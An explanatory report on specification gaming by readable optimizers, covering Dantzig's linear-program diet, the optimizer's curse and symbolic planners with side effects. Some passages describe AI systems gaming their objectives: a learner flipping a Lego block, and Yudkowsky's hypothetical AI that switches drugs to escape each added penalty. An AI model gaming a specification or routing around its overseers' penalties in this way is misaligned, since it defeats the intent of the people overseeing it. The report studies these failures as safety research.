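# Specification gaming by fully transparent planners and search algorithms

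## What transparent optimizers are and what it means to game a specification

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for a solution that meets a task exactly as written but defeats its purpose. Much of the discussion concerns machine-learning systems, whose inner workings are hard to read. Specification gaming also happens in older, plainer software, such as programs that work out the cheapest mix of ingredients under a set of constraints, plan a series of actions towards a goal, or play chess by looking ahead move by move. People wrote the rules and objectives of these programs by hand, and anyone with the training can read them in full.

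An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of candidates for one that satisfies a stated objective or scores well on it. An optimizer is transparent if a person can read and understand its objective, its model of the world and its search procedure.

### The parts of an optimizer

A route finder is a familiar example that has all the parts. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route across a county. The *objective* is the total length of the route, the shorter the better. The *model* is a map that lists the junctions and the road segments between them, with the length of each segment. The *search procedure* could be Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm, which starts at the driver's junction with a distance of zero. At each step, it picks the nearest junction it has not yet processed and checks whether going through it gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours. It stops when it picks the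 destination, and the chain of segments that led there is the *returned solution*.

The *specification* consists of the objective, the model, and any constraints, such as a ban on driving the wrong way down a one-way street. It is the only information the optimizer has.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives much the same structure in symbols for automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. A planning problem Π has a transition function δ: A × S → S × ℝ, which takes an action and a state and gives the next state and the cost of the action. The algorithm 𝔸 takes Π and a desired property τ, such as being the lowest-cost plan, and returns a plan π, written 𝔸: Π × τ ↦ π. Anything the person specifying the problem had in mind but didn't put in Π or τ has no influence on π.

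Planning researchers mostly keep hints out of the model deliberately. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) cites McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it describes what actions do and leaves the choice among them to the planner. This lets people write models without knowing how a planner works. But they also never write down what sort of plan they expect, so the planner has no description to compare an odd plan against.

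### Gaming, failing and surprising

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their first technical example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designers wanted the program to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The program learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

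Let *f*(*x*) be how well a candidate *x* does under the specification, and *v*(*x*) how well it serves the author's purpose. Usually nobody has written *v* down, because an author who could would use it as the objective. A merely poor solution has a low *f*, as when the route finder returns 12 kilometres although a 10-kilometre route exists, and better search code fixes this. A loophole solution has a high *f* but a low *v*, and better search code can make that problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a weaker algorithm would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer wanted.

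Some unexpected solutions score well on both counts. Fox and colleagues describe a plan for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. An engineer might well take that step for a mistake, but it was good planning because the network had to meet peak demand in the evening without overheating, and by then the load would have been too heavy to reconfigure the flows. The standard example from game playing is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol.

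Telling a welcome surprise from a loophole takes a judgement about *v*. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and say they have no objective way to distinguish them. The same behaviour can count as either, depending on the purpose. If researchers use a video game only to test whether a learning algorithm can raise a score, an exploit that raises it is a success. Anyone who calls a case specification gaming therefore needs to know the author's intent as well as the specification.

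### Where a specification can be wrong

The simplest fault is an objective that leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight. The driver who asks for the shortest route gets a farm track with four gates and a ford, because it saves 300 metres. The driver wanted a quick and easy drive, and length was a stand-in for that. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated organisms by mutation and selection. In a similar case from optics, an evolutionary search for a lens system beat the best known designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to penalise thickness.

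An objective can also be right while the model is wrong. Suppose a typing error records a 4-kilometre road as 400 metres. Every route that uses the road now appears 3.6 kilometres shorter than it is, so the route finder sends many drivers down it. An error that made a short road look long would be much harder to notice, because routes would avoid the road. An optimizer therefore disproportionately selects plans that look better than they are because of errors in its model.

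The remaining fault is in the logic. A delivery firm might require that whenever the van stops at a customer's door, the driver hands over the parcel within five minutes, and then ask for the shortest route that obeys this rule. That route has length zero. The van stays in the depot and breaks no rule because it never stops at a door, and an "if A then G" requirement is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The words of the rule mean what the firm thinks they mean and the map is accurate, but the formula allows a route the firm did not want.

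The main reason to separate these faults is that they need different repairs (a new term in the objective, a corrected map, a rewritten formula), but they can overlap. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied their own well-vetted energy model as the objective. The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the computer scientists asked why the physics model did not handle that case. Because the model was the objective in that project, the error counts as a fault in both.

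Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to cover all of this. They count a simulated robot that exploits a simulator bug as a case of misspecification, because the task rested on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. The drawback of this usage is that almost any bad result from a good search counts as somebody's error of specification. This report accepts that drawback because the usage clearly separates searches that fail to meet the specification from searches that meet it.

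### Inspecting, predicting and checking

When people call a program readable, they may mean that a person can inspect its parts, predict its output, or check its output once it exists. A person can do all three with a route finder for a village. With a national road network, the parts are just as easy to inspect, because the code is the same and each map entry still means the same thing. But a person can't realistically predict the route without a computer. A driver can check the returned route's length in a few minutes by adding up its segments, but confirming that no shorter route exists is a much bigger job.

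*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in models that learn from data, and the distinctions also apply to planners and search algorithms. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Simulatability* is stricter and means that a person could take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the procedure itself, for example through a proof that it converges to a unique answer. Because a model can be too large to simulate, Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and he notes that a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

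In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run with particular data and hardware. She finds no necessary connection between these, so someone may know the algorithm perfectly but know nothing about a given run.

Checking is the sense of transparency in which planners look best. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that anyone with the model can evaluate a solution's properties independently of the method that produced it. Planning researchers have a validator called VAL, which executes a plan against the model and reports problems such as an action whose preconditions do not hold. But VAL compares a plan with the specification, so a loophole solution passes because it satisfies the specification. Catching it requires something from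 outside the specification, such as a person who knows the purpose. Fox and colleagues suggest using VAL to score plans on a measure other than the one that guided the search, which would also help if somebody thinks of the right measure.

### Why a known program can have an unknown output

The optimistic view of readable programs is old. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". One version of her point is that a machine can never surprise its makers. Turing (1950) replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had calculated too little or too carelessly to know what to expect. He attributed the opposite view to the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

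An optimizer chooses among a very large number of candidates. A street grid of twenty blocks by twenty has about 138 billion routes between opposite corners that never double back. Dijkstra's algorithm fits on a page, but nobody has ever listed those routes, and the algorithm doesn't list them either. A person who reads the specification thinks of a handful of candidates, probably ordinary ones, while the search returns an extreme one.

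Suppose one route in a million crosses a flaw in the map that makes it look shorter than every sound route. An exact search for the shortest route will always return one of these, while a person who examined a thousand routes at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding one.

In Chakraborti and colleagues' notation, the planner's algorithm 𝔸 derives the plan π from Π and τ, while the human's reasoning, 𝔸ᴴ, starts from the same Π and τ but does not reach π because the human lacks the computing power. They also describe a separate obstacle, which is that a person judges a plan with a mental model, Πᴴ, that may differ from the machine's Π. For example, a reader may silently add to the specification what any sensible person would have meant, and more computing power would not correct this. Even when the two models match, results can be hard for people to understand. Fox and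 colleagues give the example of linear programming, the standard method for optimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints, which is well understood but produces results that remain hard to explain without an appeal to authority.

Lehman and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for many programs nobody can, even in principle, predict the outcome from the algorithm's description without running the program. They credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper and use it to explain why algorithms surprise the people who wrote them.

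Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do a certain thing. A particular program may still have a shortcut, and many do. For example, nobody has to add the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one, because the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Stephen Wolfram calls a computation without any such shortcut "computationally irreducible". His view that most systems are like this is a conjecture, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) notes, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports work suggesting that whether a system is irreducible depends on how one represents the problem. The argument about optimizers doesn't need the conjecture. If the only practical way to learn what a search will return is to run it, then reading the code is not enough to know the result, even if an undiscovered shortcut exists.

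Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Most loopholes look obvious once someone explains them, so they ask readers to allow for this bias before concluding that the experimenters were careless. The request is fair, but surprise, as they note, depends on the experimenter's expectations, so a report of surprise does not prove that a more careful reader would have missed the loophole too. The organizers also picked their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a sort of greatest hits, so the anecdotes show that such things happen but give little indication of how often.

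### Which systems count

If people can read an optimizer's objective, model and search procedure, can they foresee its loophole solutions, or only recognise and repair them afterwards? The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes AI as well-founded when its overall properties follow from components with well-defined meaning. Would such AI be safe if its objective were wrong?

A case is relevant to these questions if people could read the search procedure and the objective, even if the product of the search is obscure. Evolutionary search qualifies, including the work on simulated creatures with evolved bodies and small neural networks for brains, because its procedure is a short loop that copies candidates with random changes, scores them with a fitness function, keeps the best and repeats. Creel notes that people who use genetic programming, which evolves computer programs in this way,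 may know what class of algorithm they have without understanding the algorithm itself. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Adrian Thompson used 5,000 generations of evolution to wire a chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The chip did so perfectly, but its performance got worse when Thompson disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, which should have made no difference.

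Modern deep learning narrowly fails to count as transparent, since people can read its training code too. According to Lipton, they lack an understanding of why the training procedure works and any guarantee that it will work on a new problem. Some of this criticism also applies to evolutionary search. The strongest evidence therefore comes from systems whose output, such as a list of foods with quantities or a sequence of named actions, is as easy to read as the program, because nobody can blame their failures on unreadable output.

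## A linear program for a diet that prescribed vinegar

A linear program can produce such a list of foods with quantities. It finds the best mix of ingredients, investments or supplies when everything adds up in proportion, so that twice as much cabbage costs twice as much and contains twice the vitamin C. George Dantzig, the American mathematician who formulated the idea in 1947, defined a linear program in a 2001 interview as "a system of linear inequalities, plus a linear form to be optimized". The inequalities are the constraints and the linear form is the objective. The interview is in *George Dantzig*, a profile by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

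*Optimized Diet*, part of Matoušek and Gärtner's textbook on linear programming, gives an example with three foods. Inspectors have found that a restaurant's dishes lack vitamins and fibre, so the owner must add enough vegetables to each dish to supply 0.5 mg of vitamin A, 15 mg of vitamin C and 4 g of fibre. Carrots cost €0.75 a kilogram and cabbage €0.50, but the pickled cucumbers in the cellar are valued at only €0.15 because they are unlikely to sell. The cheapest mix that meets the requirements is 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber, at 7 cents a dish. Matoušek and Gärtner concede that this mix would probably fail the next inspection, and that a realistic version of the problem would need a limit on cucumber.

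Dantzig solved such problems with the simplex method. Each constraint rules out some of the possible mixes, and the rest form a region with flat sides and sharp corners. The cost changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so if a best mix exists, at least one corner is a best mix. The method starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a better neighbouring corner, and repeats this until no neighbour is better. In a linear problem, this guarantees that no mix anywhere is better. But corners are extreme mixes. With three nutritional requirements, a corner contains at most three foods, even if the list has hundreds.

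### The cheapest adequate diet

The first large test of the simplex method was a diet problem that the economist George Stigler had already tried to solve. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) looked for the lowest cost of the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins that nutritionists considered adequate. He had nine nutritional requirements and prices for 77 foods, but knew of no exact method. He discarded foods that were worse in every respect than some mixture of others, then tried a handful of the 510 ways of combining the rest. His best diet cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

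In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recounts that Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards solved the same problem exactly in the autumn of 1947. It had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators needed about 120 man-days to solve it. The true minimum was $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure. The optimal diet consisted of wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans.

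Stigler knew that few people would want to eat that all year. The blog Conversable Economist quotes his remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". He noted that dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of various foods. He wanted to separate the cost of physical needs from the cost of everything else, so a monotonous diet served his purpose. Dantzig, in contrast, intended to eat the diet he later computed.

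### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson was sceptical and pointed out that their models produced schedules for other people to follow.

Dantzig capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day. He no longer cared about cost. In his experience, people on diets were always hungry, so he wanted to maximise the feeling of being full. No table lists fullness, so after much thought he used the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. He had data on more than 500 foods punched into cards and ran the program on RAND's IBM 701, an early electronic computer. His wife Anne had agreed to cook whatever diet it returned.

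The first menu was a bit odd but conceivable, except that it contained 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig looked for a mistake and found that his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every gram counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and took it off the list.

The next day's menu looked plausible apart from 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig dissolved four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day. According to Dantzig, this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

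The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered to buy some finely milled bran and limit him to a couple of cupfuls. With that limit in the model, the fourth menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne, who had seen some good ideas in the menus, then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

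Dantzig recalled all of this nearly forty years later, and his memory of the details shifted. In the 2001 interview the vinegar came to "a couple of gallons", he tasted five cubes instead of four, and the limit was two a day instead of three. He added that a humorous sketch of the episode by his friend Andrew Vazsonyi did not match what he remembered. Matoušek and Gärtner tell a version with several litres of vinegar and describe the story as one "whose truth is not entirely out of the question".

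The smaller amount of vinegar is more plausible. Five hundred US gallons weigh about 1.9 tonnes, which would fit under a limit of 1,500 calories only if the data also gave vinegar fewer than 0.08 calories per 100 g. Real vinegar has about 20, so the limit allows 7.5 kg, or about two gallons. Dantzig's two accounts agree on the order of events, the 200 cubes and how the experiment ended. The story is good evidence of the kinds of fault he met, but its numbers are unreliable, and his word is the only evidence for his claim about the origin of upper bounds.

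### What was wrong each time

The program prescribed vinegar because its data wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. Correcting that entry would have fixed the problem, but Dantzig deleted vinegar from the data instead. This did no harm because nobody wants a vinegar diet.

The bouillon data may well have been right. A stock cube is mostly dry matter, and much of it is salt, which has weight but no calories. The program had no limit on salt. The people who drew up the nutritional requirements had no reason to include one, because they were writing for readers who already knew not to consume that much salt. Dantzig copied the requirements into the program without adding a limit.

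The program switched to molasses because of the new limit on bran. Dantzig attributed the switch to the two foods' similar nutritional contents. The limit left the program's objective unchanged, and molasses scored nearly as high on it as bran.

The last three menus all went wrong because of the objective. Salt, bran and sugar syrup have a lot of dry weight for their calories, but eating two pounds of molasses doesn't leave a person pleasantly full. Dantzig doesn't mention changing the formula for fullness in either account. He kept adding limits on particular foods, probably because that was easier. He told his interviewer that dropping or capping a food took little effort, while a better formula would have required him to work out what makes people feel full.

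Dantzig was about as well placed as anyone to foresee these menus, because he had invented the method, chosen the objective and assembled the data. He still learned about the vinegar only from the output, and then traced it to a single entry in a table.

### Why a patch brings in the next food

The mechanism is easier to follow in a simplified problem with only the calorie limit. Let *x*ᵢ be the amount of food *i* in units of 100 g, *d*ᵢ its dry weight per 100 g and *c*ᵢ its calories per 100 g. The program maximises Σ*d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ subject to Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 1,500 and *x*ᵢ ≥ 0. Food *i* provides *d*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ grams of dry weight per calorie, so the best plan takes all 1,500 calories from the food with the highest ratio. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

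| Food | Dry weight (g per 100 g) | Calories per 100 g | Dry weight per calorie (g) | Amount for 1,500 calories | Total dry weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar, as entered | 100 | 2 | 50 | 75 kg | 75 kg |
| Bouillon cubes | 96 | 160 | 0.60 | 940 g | 900 g |
| Bran | 90 | 225 | 0.40 | 670 g | 600 g |
| Molasses | 76 | 200 | 0.38 | 750 g | 570 g |
| Potatoes | 24 | 80 | 0.30 | 1.9 kg | 450 g |

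The optimum is 75 kg of vinegar. Without vinegar, it is 940 g of bouillon cubes, and if those are deleted too, it is 670 g of bran. Each deletion makes the next food in the same ranking the optimum, and it takes four deletions to reach potatoes. With real values of about 5 g of dry matter and 20 calories per 100 g, vinegar would have a ratio of 0.25 g of dry matter per calorie and rank last.

Now suppose the author caps bran at 100 g instead of deleting it. That uses 225 calories, and the remaining 1,275 go to about 640 g of molasses. The cap has removed 85 per cent of the bran, but the total dry weight has fallen only from 600 g to about 575 g, or 4 per cent. A patch barely lowers the optimizer's score when a close substitute exists. Deleting vinegar, by contrast, cut the total from 75 kg to 900 g, because no other food had such a large error in its entry. Removing a single wrong number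 fixes the problem, but when an objective overvalues a whole class of solutions, a patch usually just moves the search from one to another. This happened to Krcah, who patched a jumping test for simulated creatures twice.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives this pattern its name. If an optimizer ranks *X* first and its designers add a penalty to exclude *X*, the new top-ranked option may be *X*′, the option most like *X* that escapes the penalty. In his example, an imaginary AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the penalties don't cover, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin.

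Yudkowsky expects the problem only when the search keeps using the criterion that favoured *X*, nobody has a complete definition of what is valuable, and the options are too complicated for anyone to describe all the neighbours of *X*. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because a person can check the whole board. Dantzig's problem lies in between. His list of five hundred foods was long, but with enough patience he could have put a sensible limit on every item. The teaching version in NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* sets a maximum for each food and each nutrient from the start.

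Limits of this kind bring back the subjective ground rules that Dantzig had replaced with a single objective function, a change he counted among his main contributions. He recalled that before 1947 military planners worked with hundreds of these rules, such as asking General Arnold which alternative he preferred. A limit of three bouillon cubes is a ground rule, and so is Anne's couple of cupfuls of bran. With enough of them, a program returns a decent diet largely because somebody has already decided how much of each food is reasonable.

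A reader replying to Yudkowsky's article agreed that ad hoc penalties would fail but doubted that anyone would build an advanced system that way, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky answered that he did expect advanced systems to maximise something over a rich set of options. Dantzig's experience can't settle what AI developers will do, but it is an example of a very capable person choosing ad hoc limits when each one was easy to add and a mistake risked only a bad meal.

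### The optimizer's curse

The vinegar was one wrong entry in a table of more than 500 foods, and the program selected it. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why top-ranked options tend to be overestimated. They consider business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the client should expect to be disappointed, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is in its favour.

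In the proof, *a* is the chosen option, *b* is the truly best option, *V* is an estimate and *μ* is a true value. Since *b* is truly best, *μ*_b is at least *μ*_a, so *V*_a − *μ*_a is at least *V*_a − *μ*_b. Since *a* has the highest estimate, *V*_a is at least *V*_b, so *V*_a − *μ*_b is at least *V*_b − *μ*_b. Because *b*'s estimate is unbiased, *V*_b − *μ*_b averages zero. On average, the client therefore overrates the chosen option by at least zero, and in practice nearly always by more.

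In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, because a longer list gives the search more chances to find a large error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general formula for this average as *n*∫*v* *F*(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹ *f*(*v*) d*v*, where *n* is the number of options and their estimates have density *f* and cumulative distribution *F*. For 500 options, roughly the length of Dantzig's list, the average is about 3.04.

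The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first published 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, which they fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The effect also shrinks when the estimates share the same errors. If a food table understated the dry weight of every food by the same proportion, the ranking would not change.

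When the options are equally good, the curse only makes the client too hopeful, since any other choice would have turned out the same. It leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but dice rolls have shifted their labels by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

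Dantzig's table was more like the boxes than the normal case. Most entries were presumably about right and one was absurd, and such gross errors can inflate the winner by far more than three standard deviations. A linear program also chooses how much of each option to use, so without a constraint to prevent it, it will assign the whole calorie allowance to the mistaken entry. The search that piled all its carbon atoms onto a single point exploited a flaw in its energy model in much the same way. The bouillon also fits if dry weight is treated as an estimate of fullness, although the error in that estimate was systematic and the theorem assumes errors that average out.

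Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement about plausible values made before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves towards the prior. Somebody who knew roughly how much dry matter foods contain per calorie would have discounted the vinegar figure heavily. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. In Dantzig's case they would have come from common sense about food, which the program lacked.

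Investment managers have met the same problem. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by trading off its expected return against its variance, a measure of risk, and a computer can find the best trade-off exactly. But the expected returns are estimates, and the optimizer allocates too much money to assets whose returns the analyst has overestimated. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) wrote that the method's major problem is its tendency "to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". He warned that without constraints it could do worse than investing equal amounts in every asset.

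Mark Kritzman dismissed this description as hype in 2006, based on two worked examples. Michaud (2019) disagreed in *Comment on: Kritzman*, though as the head of an investment firm he was hardly neutral. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil (2024), in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, treated the method's extreme sensitivity to errors in expected returns as well known. They use robust optimization, which plans for a range of possible returns around each estimate instead of relying on one figure.

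Michaud wanted investors to keep optimizing, but with better inputs, priors and constraints based on investment judgement, much like Dantzig's limits on bouillon and bran. Dantzig held a similar view. When his interviewer asked for the most invalid criticism of optimization, he chose the claim that it is a waste of time because nobody knows the exact input data. But he also said that planners' models assume the data are exact, and that everyone should be working on planning under uncertainty.

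## Symbolic planners that meet the stated goal and damage something unstated

Unlike Dantzig's program, which chose amounts of food, a symbolic planner chooses actions and puts them in order. Its output is a list of named steps such as "unlock the door". The Stanford Research Institute built one of the first, STRIPS, in 1971 to direct Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed objects around. Researchers still describe planning problems in a simplified version of the STRIPS language.

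### Facts, actions and goals

In that language, a state is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set is false. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the planner can use it, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, applying *a* produces the state (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*). Facts on neither list stay the same. The goal *G* is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and a plan is any permitted sequence of actions that ends in a state containing *G*. Researchers call planning "classical" when the planner knows the whole state, every action has one predictable result, and only the planner's actions change the state.

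In an example from *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), a person is at home behind a locked front door and does not have the keys. The goal is to be outside with the keys, and the plan has three actions.

| After this step | Inside | Has keys | Door locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | yes |
| Get keys | yes | yes | yes |
| Unlock | yes | yes | no |
| Exit | no | yes | no |

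The plan meets the goal but leaves the front door unlocked. Three true-or-false facts give eight possible states, and two of those states satisfy the goal, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked. The planner treats both as equally good. Locking the door would add a fourth action, so a planner that searches for the shortest plan will always leave it unlocked.

The example also contains a small model error. As printed, the exit action's only precondition is that the person is inside, so the shortest plan has two actions, getting the keys and walking out through the locked door. A human reader is unlikely to notice the error because people know that a locked door has to be unlocked first.

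Real problems are much larger. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action "load" stands for 45 million possible steps. Nobody could read through everything that these short rules allow.

### Making side effects cost something

Planning researchers use the term "side effect" for any change that a plan causes but its goal did not mention, such as a door left unlocked. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues set out to make planners avoid these changes.

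Their main example is a grid called the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to reach a factory, and it leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither animal can enter an oily cell. The stated goal is only that the truck reach the factory. The direct route achieves this but cuts the animals off from all three places. The truck can also clean up to three cells, which, with a well-chosen route, leaves only one of the places out of reach. Cleaning doesn't help the truck reach the factory, though, so an ordinary planner wouldn't normally include it.

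Klassen and colleagues measure the damage in three ways: by counting the facts the plan changed beyond those specified in the goal, the goals that other agents could reach before the plan but not after it, and the other agents' plans that no longer work. When an agent can no longer reach a goal, any plan it had for that goal also fails. A plan can also fail while its goal stays reachable, for instance when the raccoon can still get to the fountain by a detour.

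They minimise these counts by rewriting the planning problem so that side effects are penalised. In the front-door example, the planner first gets the person outside with the keys. It then takes a special action that marks the main goal as reached and rules out any further ordinary actions. Next, it must check off every fact that the goal left out, which here is only the lock. Checking it off adds no penalty if the door is locked, as it was at the start, and a penalty of 1 otherwise. Ordinary actions add no penalty, so the planner gets the lowest total by locking the door before it marks the main goal as reached.

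For broken plans, the planner instead checks off each of the other agents' plans. Working backwards from the end of a plan gives the facts needed for its last step, then for its last two steps, and so on. If the state after the truck's journey satisfies any of these conditions, the animal can still finish its plan, and the planner checks it off without a penalty. Checking for lost goals takes more work. The rewritten problem saves a copy of the state when the truck arrives, and the planner then acts as the beaver and tries to reach the tree. It restores the copy before trying the next goal, and receives a penalty for each goal it fails to reach.

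Klassen and colleagues tested this on the wildlife domain and on adapted versions of three competition domains. Their results for the ten distinct problems add up to these totals.

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Other agents' plans broken (of 52) | Other agents' goals lost (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
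| Lost goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed facts helped the other agents only a little. In one floor-painting problem, it cut the number of changed facts from six to two, but the new plan made another agent's goal unreachable, which the ordinary plan had not. A planner that treats every change as equally bad will accept one disastrous change to avoid several harmless ones.

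The other two measures worked much better but made planning slower. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning on the rewritten versions took between 5 and 97 seconds, plus the time to rewrite them. Someone also has to list the goals or plans worth protecting, which Klassen and colleagues did by hand. This list is another specification that can have gaps, and they warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might disrupt others that nobody had listed.

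These experiments are weak evidence of how often planners do damage. Klassen and colleagues chose the domains because agents in them could interfere with each other, yet ordinary planning left every listed goal achievable in seven of the ten problems. Half of the goals that became unachievable were in the wildlife domain, which they had designed to illustrate such damage.

### Why planning research has few recorded cases

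Documented accidents of this kind are hard to find in planning research. Klassen and colleagues call incomplete objectives an overlooked topic in classical planning, and suggest this may be because people usually design planning domains by hand for a specific task. Such a domain often has no symbols for anything outside the task. If a model of a delivery robot has no fact for a broken vase, the robot might break one without the planner or a validator such as VAL detecting it.

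*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise from the same year, develops this explanation. It describes a hand-built model and its goal as typically "in harmony", because people developed them together. The goal covers exactly the parts of the modelled state that somebody wanted changed or left alone. Benchmarks such as those of the International Planning Competition also assume that goals are complete. Any plan that meets the goal counts as correct, so a researcher can run a planner on thousands of these problems without recording any side effects.

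The short record is therefore weak evidence that planners are safe. It may be short because careful authors left few gaps, or because hardly anybody was looking for them.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect goals and models to stop matching so well when planners use models learned from data, because the person who sets the goal will no longer be the person who built the model. The person setting the goal may not think of the vase, whereas building the model by hand might have forced them to. They may not know that the model includes a fact for broken vases, and so leave it out of the goal. They may misread the model's vocabulary, for example by guessing wrongly how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may be unable to represent the damage, or may wrongly treat it as impossible. If planners reach the general public, untrained users may expect them to fill in obvious omissions,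 as another person would.

This is an argument about how people work, and the paper offers no data for it. It also gives a reason for hope, because a planner can only avoid damage that its model can represent, and a large learned model may contain facts about oil or vases that a hand-built one would have left out. The paper mentions other remedies that involve the user, such as asking them which features of the world are safe to change or offering them several plans to choose from. Someone comparing plans might spot a side effect that the model can't represent, but choosing takes effort that people can't always spare.

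### A flaw matters only if a plan uses it

Some researchers check a planning model for dangers before anyone plans with it. They use a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states for violations of a stated rule. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue that these checks produce false alarms when they ignore the planner's goal.

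The example comes from the 2014 International Planning Competition. Divers enter a flooded cave to photograph places inside it. A diver can hold up to four oxygen tanks, uses one for every swim and one for every photograph, and can surface only at the entrance. Under the safety rule, a diver who is underwater anywhere but the entrance must have a full tank in hand or within reach.

Shrinah and Eder first checked the rule on its own. The search found a violation in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water, swims to the first location and has no air left to swim back. But the diver takes no photograph, so no planner whose goal is a photograph would return this sequence.

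Shrinah and Eder then added the full goal, which is a photograph of the first location and the diver back on the surface. The checker found a sequence in which the diver completes the mission safely, goes back into the water and runs out of air. A planner would have stopped once it reached the goal, so they blocked all actions after that point. An exhaustive search then found no violation. In temporal logic, they search for a sequence that satisfies F(¬*p*) ∧ F(*g*), where *p* is the safety rule, *g* is the goal and F means "at some point".

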